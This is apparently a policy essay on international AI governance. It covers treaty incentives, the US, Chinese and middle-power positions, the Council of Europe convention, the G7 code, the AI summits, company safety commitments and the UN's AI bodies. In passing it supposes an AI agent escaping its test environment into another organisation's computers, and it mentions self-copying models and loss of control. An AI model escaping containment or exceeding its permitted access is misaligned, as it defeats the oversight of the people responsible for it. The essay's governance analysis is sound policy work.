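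According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks an international agreement is in every country's rational interest, as it was with nuclear risks. The example supports this for any d above zero, since both countries prefer an outcome of 0 to the result of a race. But when d is 2%, neither country has an interest in keeping the agreement once the other has signed.

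The example also leaves out the benefits of AI. Suppose faster progress brings each racing country new medicines and growth worth 10. At a d of 2%, two racing countries would then score 2 each, which is better than holding back, so there would be no problem for a treaty to solve. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A government that expects large benefits and a small danger can reject a treaty without being reckless by its own estimate.

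### Demanding treaties and popular ones

When more than two countries are involved, the drafters have to choose between a strict treaty and a widely joined one. In 1994, Barrett found that environmental agreements that no outside authority can enforce attract many members mainly when they achieve little more than the countries would on their own. The more a treaty demands, the more a country saves by staying out while others protect it.

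In the earlier example, ten host countries each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a worldwide disaster, which makes the total risk 9.6%. If four of them join a strict treaty that cuts each member's risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 6.2%. If all ten join a weak treaty that cuts each member's risk to 0.7%, the total falls to about 6.8%, so the strict treaty is better. But if the weak treaty cut each country's risk to 0.6%, it would be the better one, with a total of about 5.8%.

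Which countries join a treaty can matter more than how many. Most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, so a treaty with 150 members that omits both would leave most of the danger in place. A common minimum is meant to ease Barrett's trade-off by imposing only a few duties. These would be light for most countries, which have no frontier developers, but demanding for the two whose consent matters most.

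### The United States

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI altogether. Its fullest argument is in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a speech the White House science adviser gave in New Delhi in February (Kratsios, 2026). Kratsios argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that central control in the name of safety would make it more likely that somebody uses AI for tyranny. He also argued that rules based on speculative risks would protect established companies from new competitors and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have supplied abundant energy but went largely unused for decades.

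The administration repeated its position in June at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called for an end to "the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in a rival organisation proposed by China, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that companies, not governments, had built the frontier of technology in the United States. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement at the summit that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

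The July disclosures did not change this. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures.

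The US government also distrusts the people who would write the rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies that tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Chatham House adds that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. A treaty would therefore limit the government's choices without giving it any new power over its industry.

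The American argument is strong against a single world rulebook. It resembles Oates's case for local government, and Kratsios is right that excessive caution can lead to deaths, for example by delaying a medicine. But Oates's theorem fails when harm crosses borders, and Kratsios did not answer that objection in his New Delhi speech. American law can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a model that helps people make pathogens. A country that leads in AI would therefore still gain from a treaty, because the treaty would restrain others.

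The US administration hasn't ruled out all cooperation. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that officials were discussing the benefits of working with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not yet decided what to do (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation also lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among this autumn's developments. Washington might accept a common minimum if it covered a short list of specific harms and left all enforcement to national governments. It would find binding inspections much harder to accept.

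### China

China supports international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the main channel and combines safety work, such as testing for risks, with open-source AI, shared infrastructure and training for developing countries. That month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it might not supervise frontier developers.

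China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides and powers that seek "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models instead (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Fu's position has a serious argument behind it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Beijing has reason to suspect that safety rules written by an American-led club would preserve the American lead. The UN, by contrast, gives every country a seat. A ministry that runs an open model on its own computers also doesn't have to worry that a foreign company or government will switch it off.

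Chinese officials have also spoken of losing control of AI. Kulkarni's *AI must serve humanity, not endanger it* (2026), an opinion article in China Daily, recalls a July 2023 Security Council debate in which Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, warned that AI's impact might exceed the limits of human understanding. Zhang said people must keep the ability to press a stop button. In the two-country example, Beijing apparently doesn't set d at zero.

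China gives up little by supporting the UN as long as UN talks produce nothing binding. According to Chatham House, China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to its models' trained parameters or training processes. Its support for open models also conflicts with any shared minimum rules, which would have to ban the release of the most dangerous ones. If China offered the United States limited inspections, or passed a law against releasing models with certain abilities, that would be much better evidence of its intentions than another speech.

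Russia takes a position between the two. Its representative told the Security Council that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should choose its own controls and that any talks should proceed by consensus between governments (尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). This would rule out the common minimum unless Russia agreed to all of it.

### Middle powers

Countries such as France, Canada and South Korea have skilled researchers and large economies but far less computing power than the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It argues that a country that adopts foreign models depends on a supplier that can cut it off, copy its data or sell it inferior versions, while a country that avoids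 them falls behind economically and militarily.

Europe depends on the United States for access to some advanced AI, which gives it good reason to stay on friendly terms with Washington. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. It lifted the order on 1 July, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, describe the stated reason for it as overstated. On 25 June, while the order was still in force, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined the American supply-chain group.

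Middle powers depend on other countries for frontier technology, and Chatham House finds that worry about access to it has made them less willing to regulate. It also finds that the EU and Britain have both shifted towards competitiveness and investment. A government may fear that if it presses Washington for a treaty, its companies will wait longer for the next AI model.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier models together. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so it makes sense to share the cost. They project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten countries splitting that cost equally would pay about $2 billion each. The talent may be available too, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

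Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that the plan has weaknesses. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States and will probably still be well behind in 2030. Engineers can now spread one training run across data centres in several countries, but nobody has shown that the newest methods work for the largest models. A partnership also would not be safer by default, although its members could choose to put trustworthiness before speed.

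A successful partnership would have mixed effects on a two-level framework. It would add another frontier host, and in the ten-country example each additional host raises the total risk. But one joint project is easier to inspect than several national ones, and its members could write the common minimum into its founding agreement. They would also have more influence in later negotiations than they have as customers. France seems to want both independence and oversight. President Macron told the General Assembly that each region should have its own computing power and models, and be able to audit the systems it uses (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

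### Developing countries

Many developing countries want global rules on AI, but for different reasons than most safety campaigners. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

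That order of priorities makes sense for a country whose hospitals lack reliable electricity and whose regulator has no AI specialists. Such a country gains little from joining a negotiation if none of its officials can judge a test for pathogen risk. Kulkarni argues more broadly that national laws are necessary but can't stop powerful countries from trying to maintain their dominance, and that if the gains from AI stay in rich countries, the global South will face deeper inequality and new security risks.

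Developing countries do not all agree. At the General Assembly in September, President Lula of Brazil called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Liberia's ambassador warned the Security Council that today's hesitation could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". India has put more weight on innovation. In India's statement, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, George (2025) asked for standards that address risks but also promote innovation and make the benefits accessible to all.

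The United States and China are competing for these countries. Kratsios said the countries face two extra barriers, finance and technical skill, and offered loans, a new World Bank fund and volunteer specialists to help them adopt American AI. China offers open models, training and membership of an organisation based in Shanghai. A government can accept both offers, and neither requires it to support limits on frontier AI. Chatham House observes that many countries in the global South care more about access to technology than about writing their own rules.

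Small countries' support for a common minimum standard may depend on what they are offered in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty could offer computing time and training in the same way. Suppose the treaty's duties would cost a small country $5 million a year in specialist staff, and the country values the added protection at $2 million. It would need $3 million a year in aid to break even. Giving that much to 100 such countries would cost $300 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest worldwide in 2026. Rich countries could afford this, but they have not yet decided that these signatures are worth paying for.

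### Military AI

Governments are least willing to accept limits on their armed forces. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that encourages adoption and orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

The argument for an exemption is that a country can't show its enemies how its weapons work, and that falling behind in a war may be fatal. In the two-country example, raising F from 30 to 100 raises the threshold at which a country should hold back against a racing rival from 15% to 50%. President Zelenskyy, whose country has been at war for four and a half years, told the General Assembly that AI could soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and asked for peace before then. Ukraine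 could hardly stop using AI while Russia continued to use it.

A broad military exemption would leave a large gap in a common minimum, because the same model can find flaws in a company's network or in an enemy's power grid. A developer could also avoid the rules by calling its most dangerous project military. Drafters could narrow the gap by exempting ordinary military uses but not the few dangers that threaten everyone. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already binds armed forces, so a ban on using AI to design pathogens as weapons would add little to what its members have promised. A military duty to prevent loss of control of AI would be new. Generals might accept it, since an army has no use for a weapon it can't stop, but they would probably refuse to let foreigners check their compliance.

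Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, show how slow consensus can be. Governments have held these talks in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. They have not agreed on any binding rules, partly because the United States and Russia resist them. The UN secretary-general was still calling for controls in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. If talks on frontier AI began today and moved at the same speed, there would still be no binding rules in 2038.

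The comparison may be too pessimistic. Many armed forces want autonomous weapons, whereas no government wants to lose control of its AI. The slow process has also kept the United States and Russia in the talks. By contrast, a group of willing governments, frustrated by the same kind of consensus talks, negotiated the 1997 treaty against landmines on their own in just over a year. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. That treaty could still save many lives, because mines harm people mainly where armies lay them. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would protect its members much less.

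### Companies on both sides of the argument

Developers influence governments partly through money and knowledge. Chatham House compares the $527 billion in expected investment with the €1 billion or so that the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. It also cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Regulators often depend on developers' own test results because they lack the computers and staff to repeat the tests. Governments also lobby on behalf of their companies. France and Germany persuaded the EU to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products rely on, because they feared becoming less competitive.

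Yet some of the most powerful companies are asking for global rules that are close to a common minimum. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that voluntary restraint was not enough (Swartz's *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (2026)). OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common ways to measure what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system for checking compliance (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

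Companies face the same incentives as countries. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so it may sincerely prefer a rule that slows everybody. It may also prefer a rule that small competitors can't afford to follow, which is what Kratsios suspects. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these motives apart, but the details of a proposal offer some evidence. A duty that applies only to the largest training runs burdens the companies that ask for it, while an expensive licence for every developer would mostly burden their smaller competitors.

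Company support has not yet changed the American government's policy. Its June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary system in which developers can give officials up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and expressly avoids compulsory licences. Individual companies could go further by contractually accepting foreign inspectors, but those contracts wouldn't bind their competitors.

### Must agreement wait for a crisis?

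In its March 2026 paper, Chatham House uses examples from other fields to support the view that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. Its examples include the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. A visible disaster focuses attention and weakens those who would otherwise block a deal.

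The two-country example suggests why this could work. A disaster could persuade both governments to raise their estimate of d from 2% to 10% at the same time, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. They would still need to trust each other, and a text ready to sign would help. The paper therefore recommends drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and opening private channels between rival governments. Chatham House notes that crises usually activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones.

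Past crises give mixed evidence on whether a disaster would lead governments to agree. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl. They did not adopt one setting general safety duties for nuclear plants until 1994, and it relies on peer review without penalties. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the response was disjointed. Researchers who look for agreements that followed disasters will also tend to overlook disasters that were not followed by one.

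A crisis could even make agreement harder. If one country used AI to attack another, the victim might conclude that it needed stronger AI, which would raise F along with d. A small accident might not change anyone's mind, and the July break-ins so far have not. The largest disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control, could leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

The alternative is to start with a few willing countries. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) judged the New Delhi summit too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. Chatham House recommended that policymakers, developers and scientists work out solutions in smaller settings and use large gatherings to scale them up later. Consensus is easier to reach in a small group. If each participant had an independent 2% chance of blocking a text, a group of 20 would adopt it about 67% of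 the time, and a group of 100 only about 13%.

Pax Silica gained 24 signatories within about seven months of its launch, which shows that a small group can form quickly when membership brings benefits. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* records criticism that it is nonbinding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its growth is poor evidence that a coalition for restraint would grow as fast, because Pax Silica's members expect chips, investment and trade, while a safety treaty would require its members to give something up and would also protect countries that gave up nothing.

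A coalition of middle powers would also need leverage over the United States and China. It could get some from the Netherlands and Taiwan, which make equipment and chips that frontier developers can't easily replace. But Taiwan depends on American protection, and a threat to withhold supplies would invite retaliation from Washington or Beijing. Willing countries could more realistically start by agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, testing one another's models and drafting common minimum rules. They wouldn't need American or Chinese consent to begin, and the draft would be available if a crisis or new evidence about the risk changed either government's mind.

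## The Council of Europe treaty, the G7 and the AI summits

Groups of governments have worked together on AI outside the United Nations since at least 2019, producing one binding treaty, two sets of voluntary principles and a series of summits. The treaty covers human rights rather than worldwide disasters, and the efforts that address severe risks rely on unenforceable promises.

| Effort | Shared aim | Left to states or companies | Who belongs | On breach |
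|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Most of the means, including how to regulate private companies | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Discussion among the parties |
| OECD principles (2019) | Trustworthy AI | All implementation | More than 45 governments | No consequence |
| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Safe and trustworthy advanced AI | All implementation | The G7, with support from other countries | No consequence |
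| AI summits (2023–2026) | Severe risks at first, later opportunity and development | All implementation | From 28 countries and the EU to more than 80 countries | No consequence |
| Companies' Seoul commitments (2024) | Keeping severe risks below a limit | The limit itself | 16 companies, later 20 | Public criticism |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Mexico, took part in the negotiations.

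Article 1 of the treaty sets the aim of making the development and use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). It doesn't mention pandemics, loss of control or limits on what a model may be able to do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the treaty, and that none of them had taken on a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so.

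A determined government could still interpret the treaty as covering severe risks, because an engineered pandemic would violate the right to life and Article 16 requires each party to identify, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights. The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could in principle add a protocol on frontier AI. They are not obliged to adopt this interpretation or to add a protocol.

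### How each party chooses its own rules

Most of the treaty's duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country may not have to pass any new law. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which guides readers but isn't an authoritative interpretation, a government can rely on existing legislation, court decisions, official guidance or agreements with industry. The duty to require testing before first use applies only "where appropriate". Parties must consider whether to ban some uses of AI, but they don't have to ban any. Article 22 lets any country protect people more strongly than the treaty requires, so the treaty sets a common minimum.

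The negotiators argued most visibly over private companies. Under Article 3, every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

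In every country that joins, the treaty's duties cover a welfare office that uses AI to assess applicants. Whether they also cover a private bank using the same system depends on the country's declaration. Norway has promised to apply the duties to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the duties through its AI Act, so European companies shouldn't face a second set of rules. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a record in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists only these three declarations. The other 18 signatories have not yet committed to either approach.

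The two options may differ less than they appear to. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a legal analysis of the treaty and its drafts, finds them hard to tell apart, because even a government that takes "other measures" has a binding duty to address the risks. Taking "other measures" mainly gives a government more discretion, which makes it harder to prove that the government has failed.

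Federal countries can also limit their obligations to fit the division of power between the central government and its states or provinces, as long as the treaty binds the central government. Where a duty falls under the states' authority, the federal government must tell them about it "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified on these terms, the federal government could be encouraging some states to protect people from AI while its Justice Department challenged other states' AI laws.

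### National security, defence and research

Parties don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, so an intelligence agency and its private contractor could both be exempt. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work.

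The Council of Europe says the security exemption does not cover ordinary policing, unless national security is at stake, or non-security uses of a system that also has security uses. If an intelligence agency bought a model to search intercepted messages, that use would be exempt, but a city's use of the same model to allocate housing would not. However, the treaty gives no outside body the power to decide whether a government has used the exemption honestly.

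The treaty's exemption for research is narrower, and its wording suits the July 2026 incidents better than the wording of the EU's AI Act does. The treaty doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, "unless testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's computers may well meet this condition, particularly if it reaches people's personal data. The parties must also exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research. A common minimum could borrow this approach, which covers dangerous experiments before any product reaches the market without restricting harmless ones.

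### What happens when a party falls short

Each party must report on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of the countries that have joined. The conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations aren't binding. It has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's secretary general calls a meeting when necessary, or when a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's executive body, asks for one.

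Parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. The treaty creates no court, fines or trade penalties, and a party can leave on little more than three months' notice. In Hoffman's study of treaties, this combination of reporting and discussion without enforcement was not associated with better results.

Enforcement therefore depends on national bodies. Article 26 requires every party to have at least one independent mechanism with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This is potentially the strongest duty in the treaty, because a well-funded national regulator can investigate a company or ministry that would never come before an international conference. But each government decides how much power its regulator needs. The Council of Europe accepts that the mechanism may be part of a government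 body, provided it is sufficiently independent of those it supervises.

The European Court of Human Rights may offer a second way to enforce the AI treaty's principles in Europe. Its judgments are binding, and it often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova expects these principles to help develop human rights law through the court. A person harmed by an automated welfare decision could then win a case that the AI treaty alone would not support. But this would take years, and it wouldn't work against the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's authority.

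### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Treaty Database. Fifteen of the 20 states are members of the Council of Europe. The others are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău. This counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. The treaty will enter into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification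 came in December 2026, the treaty would start on 1 April 2027, and the first reports might not be due until April 2029.

The Montreal Protocol entered into force less than 16 months after it was signed, though it required countries to cut production of valuable chemicals. The AI treaty requires much less of countries and has been open for signature for more than two years. Light duties evidently don't guarantee quick ratification, perhaps because they give parliaments little reason to hurry.

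### Does flexibility bring in more countries?

The treaty's flexibility was deliberate. According to Stoyanova, a Council of Europe committee studied the options in 2020 and identified three advantages of a framework convention. It would avoid detailed duties that might be premature for a new technology, it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation, and governments would be more willing to join a flexible treaty. The drafters also expected that governments that chose a light approach to private companies would develop it over time.

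The claim about membership has some support. The signatures cover all but four of the Council of Europe's 46 members, if one counts the 27 countries for which the EU ratified within its powers. The United States, which hosts most frontier AI developers, also signed, and it would almost certainly have refused a treaty that regulated those companies directly.

It has had less success outside Europe. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) found that no country from Africa, Latin America or the developing parts of Asia had signed by July 2025, though five Latin American states had helped to negotiate the text. Uruguay signed that September, and the other four still have not. An older Council of Europe treaty on data protection attracted eight countries from outside Europe, and its modernised version gives individuals much more specific rights. That treaty has been open since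 1981, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that precise duties needn't deter countries outside Europe.

The treaty's rules on joining are another obstacle. Countries that took part in the negotiations can sign. A country that didn't, such as India, Brazil, Kenya or China, has to wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties, so a single government could keep China out. That may be a sensible precaution for a human rights treaty, but a treaty against worldwide disasters would need to be much easier to join.

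Critics argue that the drafters conceded too much to win the signatures they got. The drafts that Stoyanova compared became weaker over time. The first, from June 2022, covered both public and private organisations. It gave people a right to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. National authorities would have supervised compliance, under a procedure that could lead to a ban on a system. The next draft dropped the possibility of a ban. By July 2023 the drafters had also removed the direct coverage of companies and most of the individual rights, and that December they removed the word "supervision".

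In *CoE and AI Convention* (2024), an appeal published by the European legal organisation ECNL, campaigners attacked the treaty for its "blanket exemptions and weak language". Karine Caunes of CAIDP, an AI policy campaign group, was disappointed that the text didn't fully cover private companies' systems, which she considered to have the greatest impact. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, welcomed the treaty as a whole but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private ...".

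Some critics blame the United States for the changes. This is plausible, but nobody outside the negotiations can confirm it, because the organisation keeps governments' negotiating positions secret. Other governments may have wanted the same changes and let the United States take the blame.

Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but doesn't accept that general wording always produces weak duties. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into precise risk categories, and companies can use exceptions to those categories to escape its strictest rules. A broad duty to protect human rights has no such list of exceptions, and a court can apply it to systems that nobody imagined when governments drafted it.

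That defence works better for human rights than for the dangers a common minimum would cover. A court can decide what "non-discrimination" requires case by case, because each mistake harms a limited number of people and the next judgment can correct it. But courts can't learn by trial and error what counts as adequate protection against a pandemic. A treaty that let each government choose "other appropriate measures" for frontier developers would also let the least careful host government decide how much danger everyone else faced. The design suits the local level of a two-level framework, but the global level would need much firmer duties.

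### The OECD principles and the G7's Hiroshima process

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under these principles, governments and developers should make AI fair, transparent, secure and accountable, and each government decides how. Their most practical contribution may be their definition of an AI system, which the Council of Europe's negotiators copied into their treaty to help governments harmonise their terms. The EU's AI Act uses a very similar definition. Countries that share a definition can at least tell whether their laws cover the same systems.

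Japan launched the Hiroshima process in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of large democracies. On 30 October that year, the G7 adopted guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is closer to a common minimum than the Council of Europe's treaty is. Under the code, developers should look for severe dangers before and after release, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The code allows jurisdictions to apply it in different ways.

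But the code is voluntary, and the G7 excludes China. The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025 to find out whether companies follow the code. Participants answer the same questions about how they assess risks, protect their models, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Japanese telecommunications companies and much smaller firms, but no Chinese developer.

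The OECD analysed those 20 reports later in 2025 and found that developers were combining technical tests with expert judgement. Large technology companies generally described the most advanced methods. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage outside a few of those companies. The reports give smaller developers practical examples to copy, and give regulators public statements to compare with developers' later conduct.

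The companies' reports are weak evidence of compliance. Companies write their own answers, nobody checks them, and a company that doesn't report faces no penalty. Careful companies are also more likely to take part. If two developers both report that they test for biological risks, a reader may be unable to tell whether one spent an afternoon on it and the other six months. The scheme would be more useful to a two-level framework if the national testing institutes checked a sample of the answers each year. This would require the companies' consent but no new treaty.

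### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify shared risks together and to build their own policies, which might differ with national circumstances and law. This was the idea of a two-level framework, but it had no common minimum because the signatories didn't promise to require anything of developers.

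The declaration led to lasting work. The summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, and several governments set up the testing institutes that later formed a network. The Council of Europe also lists the declaration among the political declarations that inspired its treaty.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, safety began to share the agenda with innovation and inclusion. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which gave the three goals equal prominence. China did not sign it or join the ministers' promise to develop shared risk thresholds, which the ministers never fulfilled.

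France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and the focus changed along with the name. The summit's statement dealt mainly with making AI inclusive and sustainable, and covered jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. About 60 countries and international organisations, including China and India, supported the statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

The United States and Britain objected to the statement for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. It would have been hard to satisfy both governments with a single text, because the firmer commitments Britain seemed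 to want would have given Washington more to object to.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in a developing country. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, skills, economic growth and public services, and its initiatives were voluntary. American support was consistent with Kratsios's speech rejecting global governance at the same summit, because the declaration didn't establish any form of global governance.

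The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while attention to severe risks shrank. The change in focus does not fully explain the growth, because Britain had invited only a small group of countries and many later signatories never had the chance to refuse the Bletchley text. Developing countries also had good reason to want a summit about hospitals, farming and languages. But the summits were the only regular meetings where American and Chinese leaders discussed catastrophic risks from AI with other governments, and nothing in the later declarations replaced the shared work on thresholds.

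### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

The companies' commitments at Seoul were more specific than any government's. Sixteen developers, later joined by four others, promised to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds, and to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit nine months later. The group included American, European, South Korean, Emirati and Chinese companies, a wider range than the G7's reporting scheme ever attracted.

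Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by late 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded those twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting practices their competitors already had. The grades measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careful developer with poor documentation could score badly.

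Evidence about companies' conduct is harder to find. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and publishing safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Both positions were defensible because the Seoul commitments included transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results. No one had the authority to settle the dispute.

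Outsiders also cannot easily check the most important promise, to stop if a model's risks are too high, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. A developer that never has to stop may have excellent safeguards, or it may have set the threshold very high.

National and regional laws have since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. In California, a large developer could now be fined for ignoring its own safety framework, which in 2024 would have brought only criticism. Other signatories, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates, can still treat the promise as voluntary unless they sell their models in a market with such a law.

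## The United Nations, the G20 and the proposed oversight body

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can enforce commitments made by companies or governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. UN members had agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text they adopted in September 2024. In September 2026, a group of leaders asked UN members to explore creating another institution that could set standards and help check whether countries follow them.

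### The scientific panel

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general picked them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees can't serve. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

The limit on nationalities allows the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models, to supply at most four of the panel's 40 experts between them.

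The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate objected that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate, though two of the panel's members are American.

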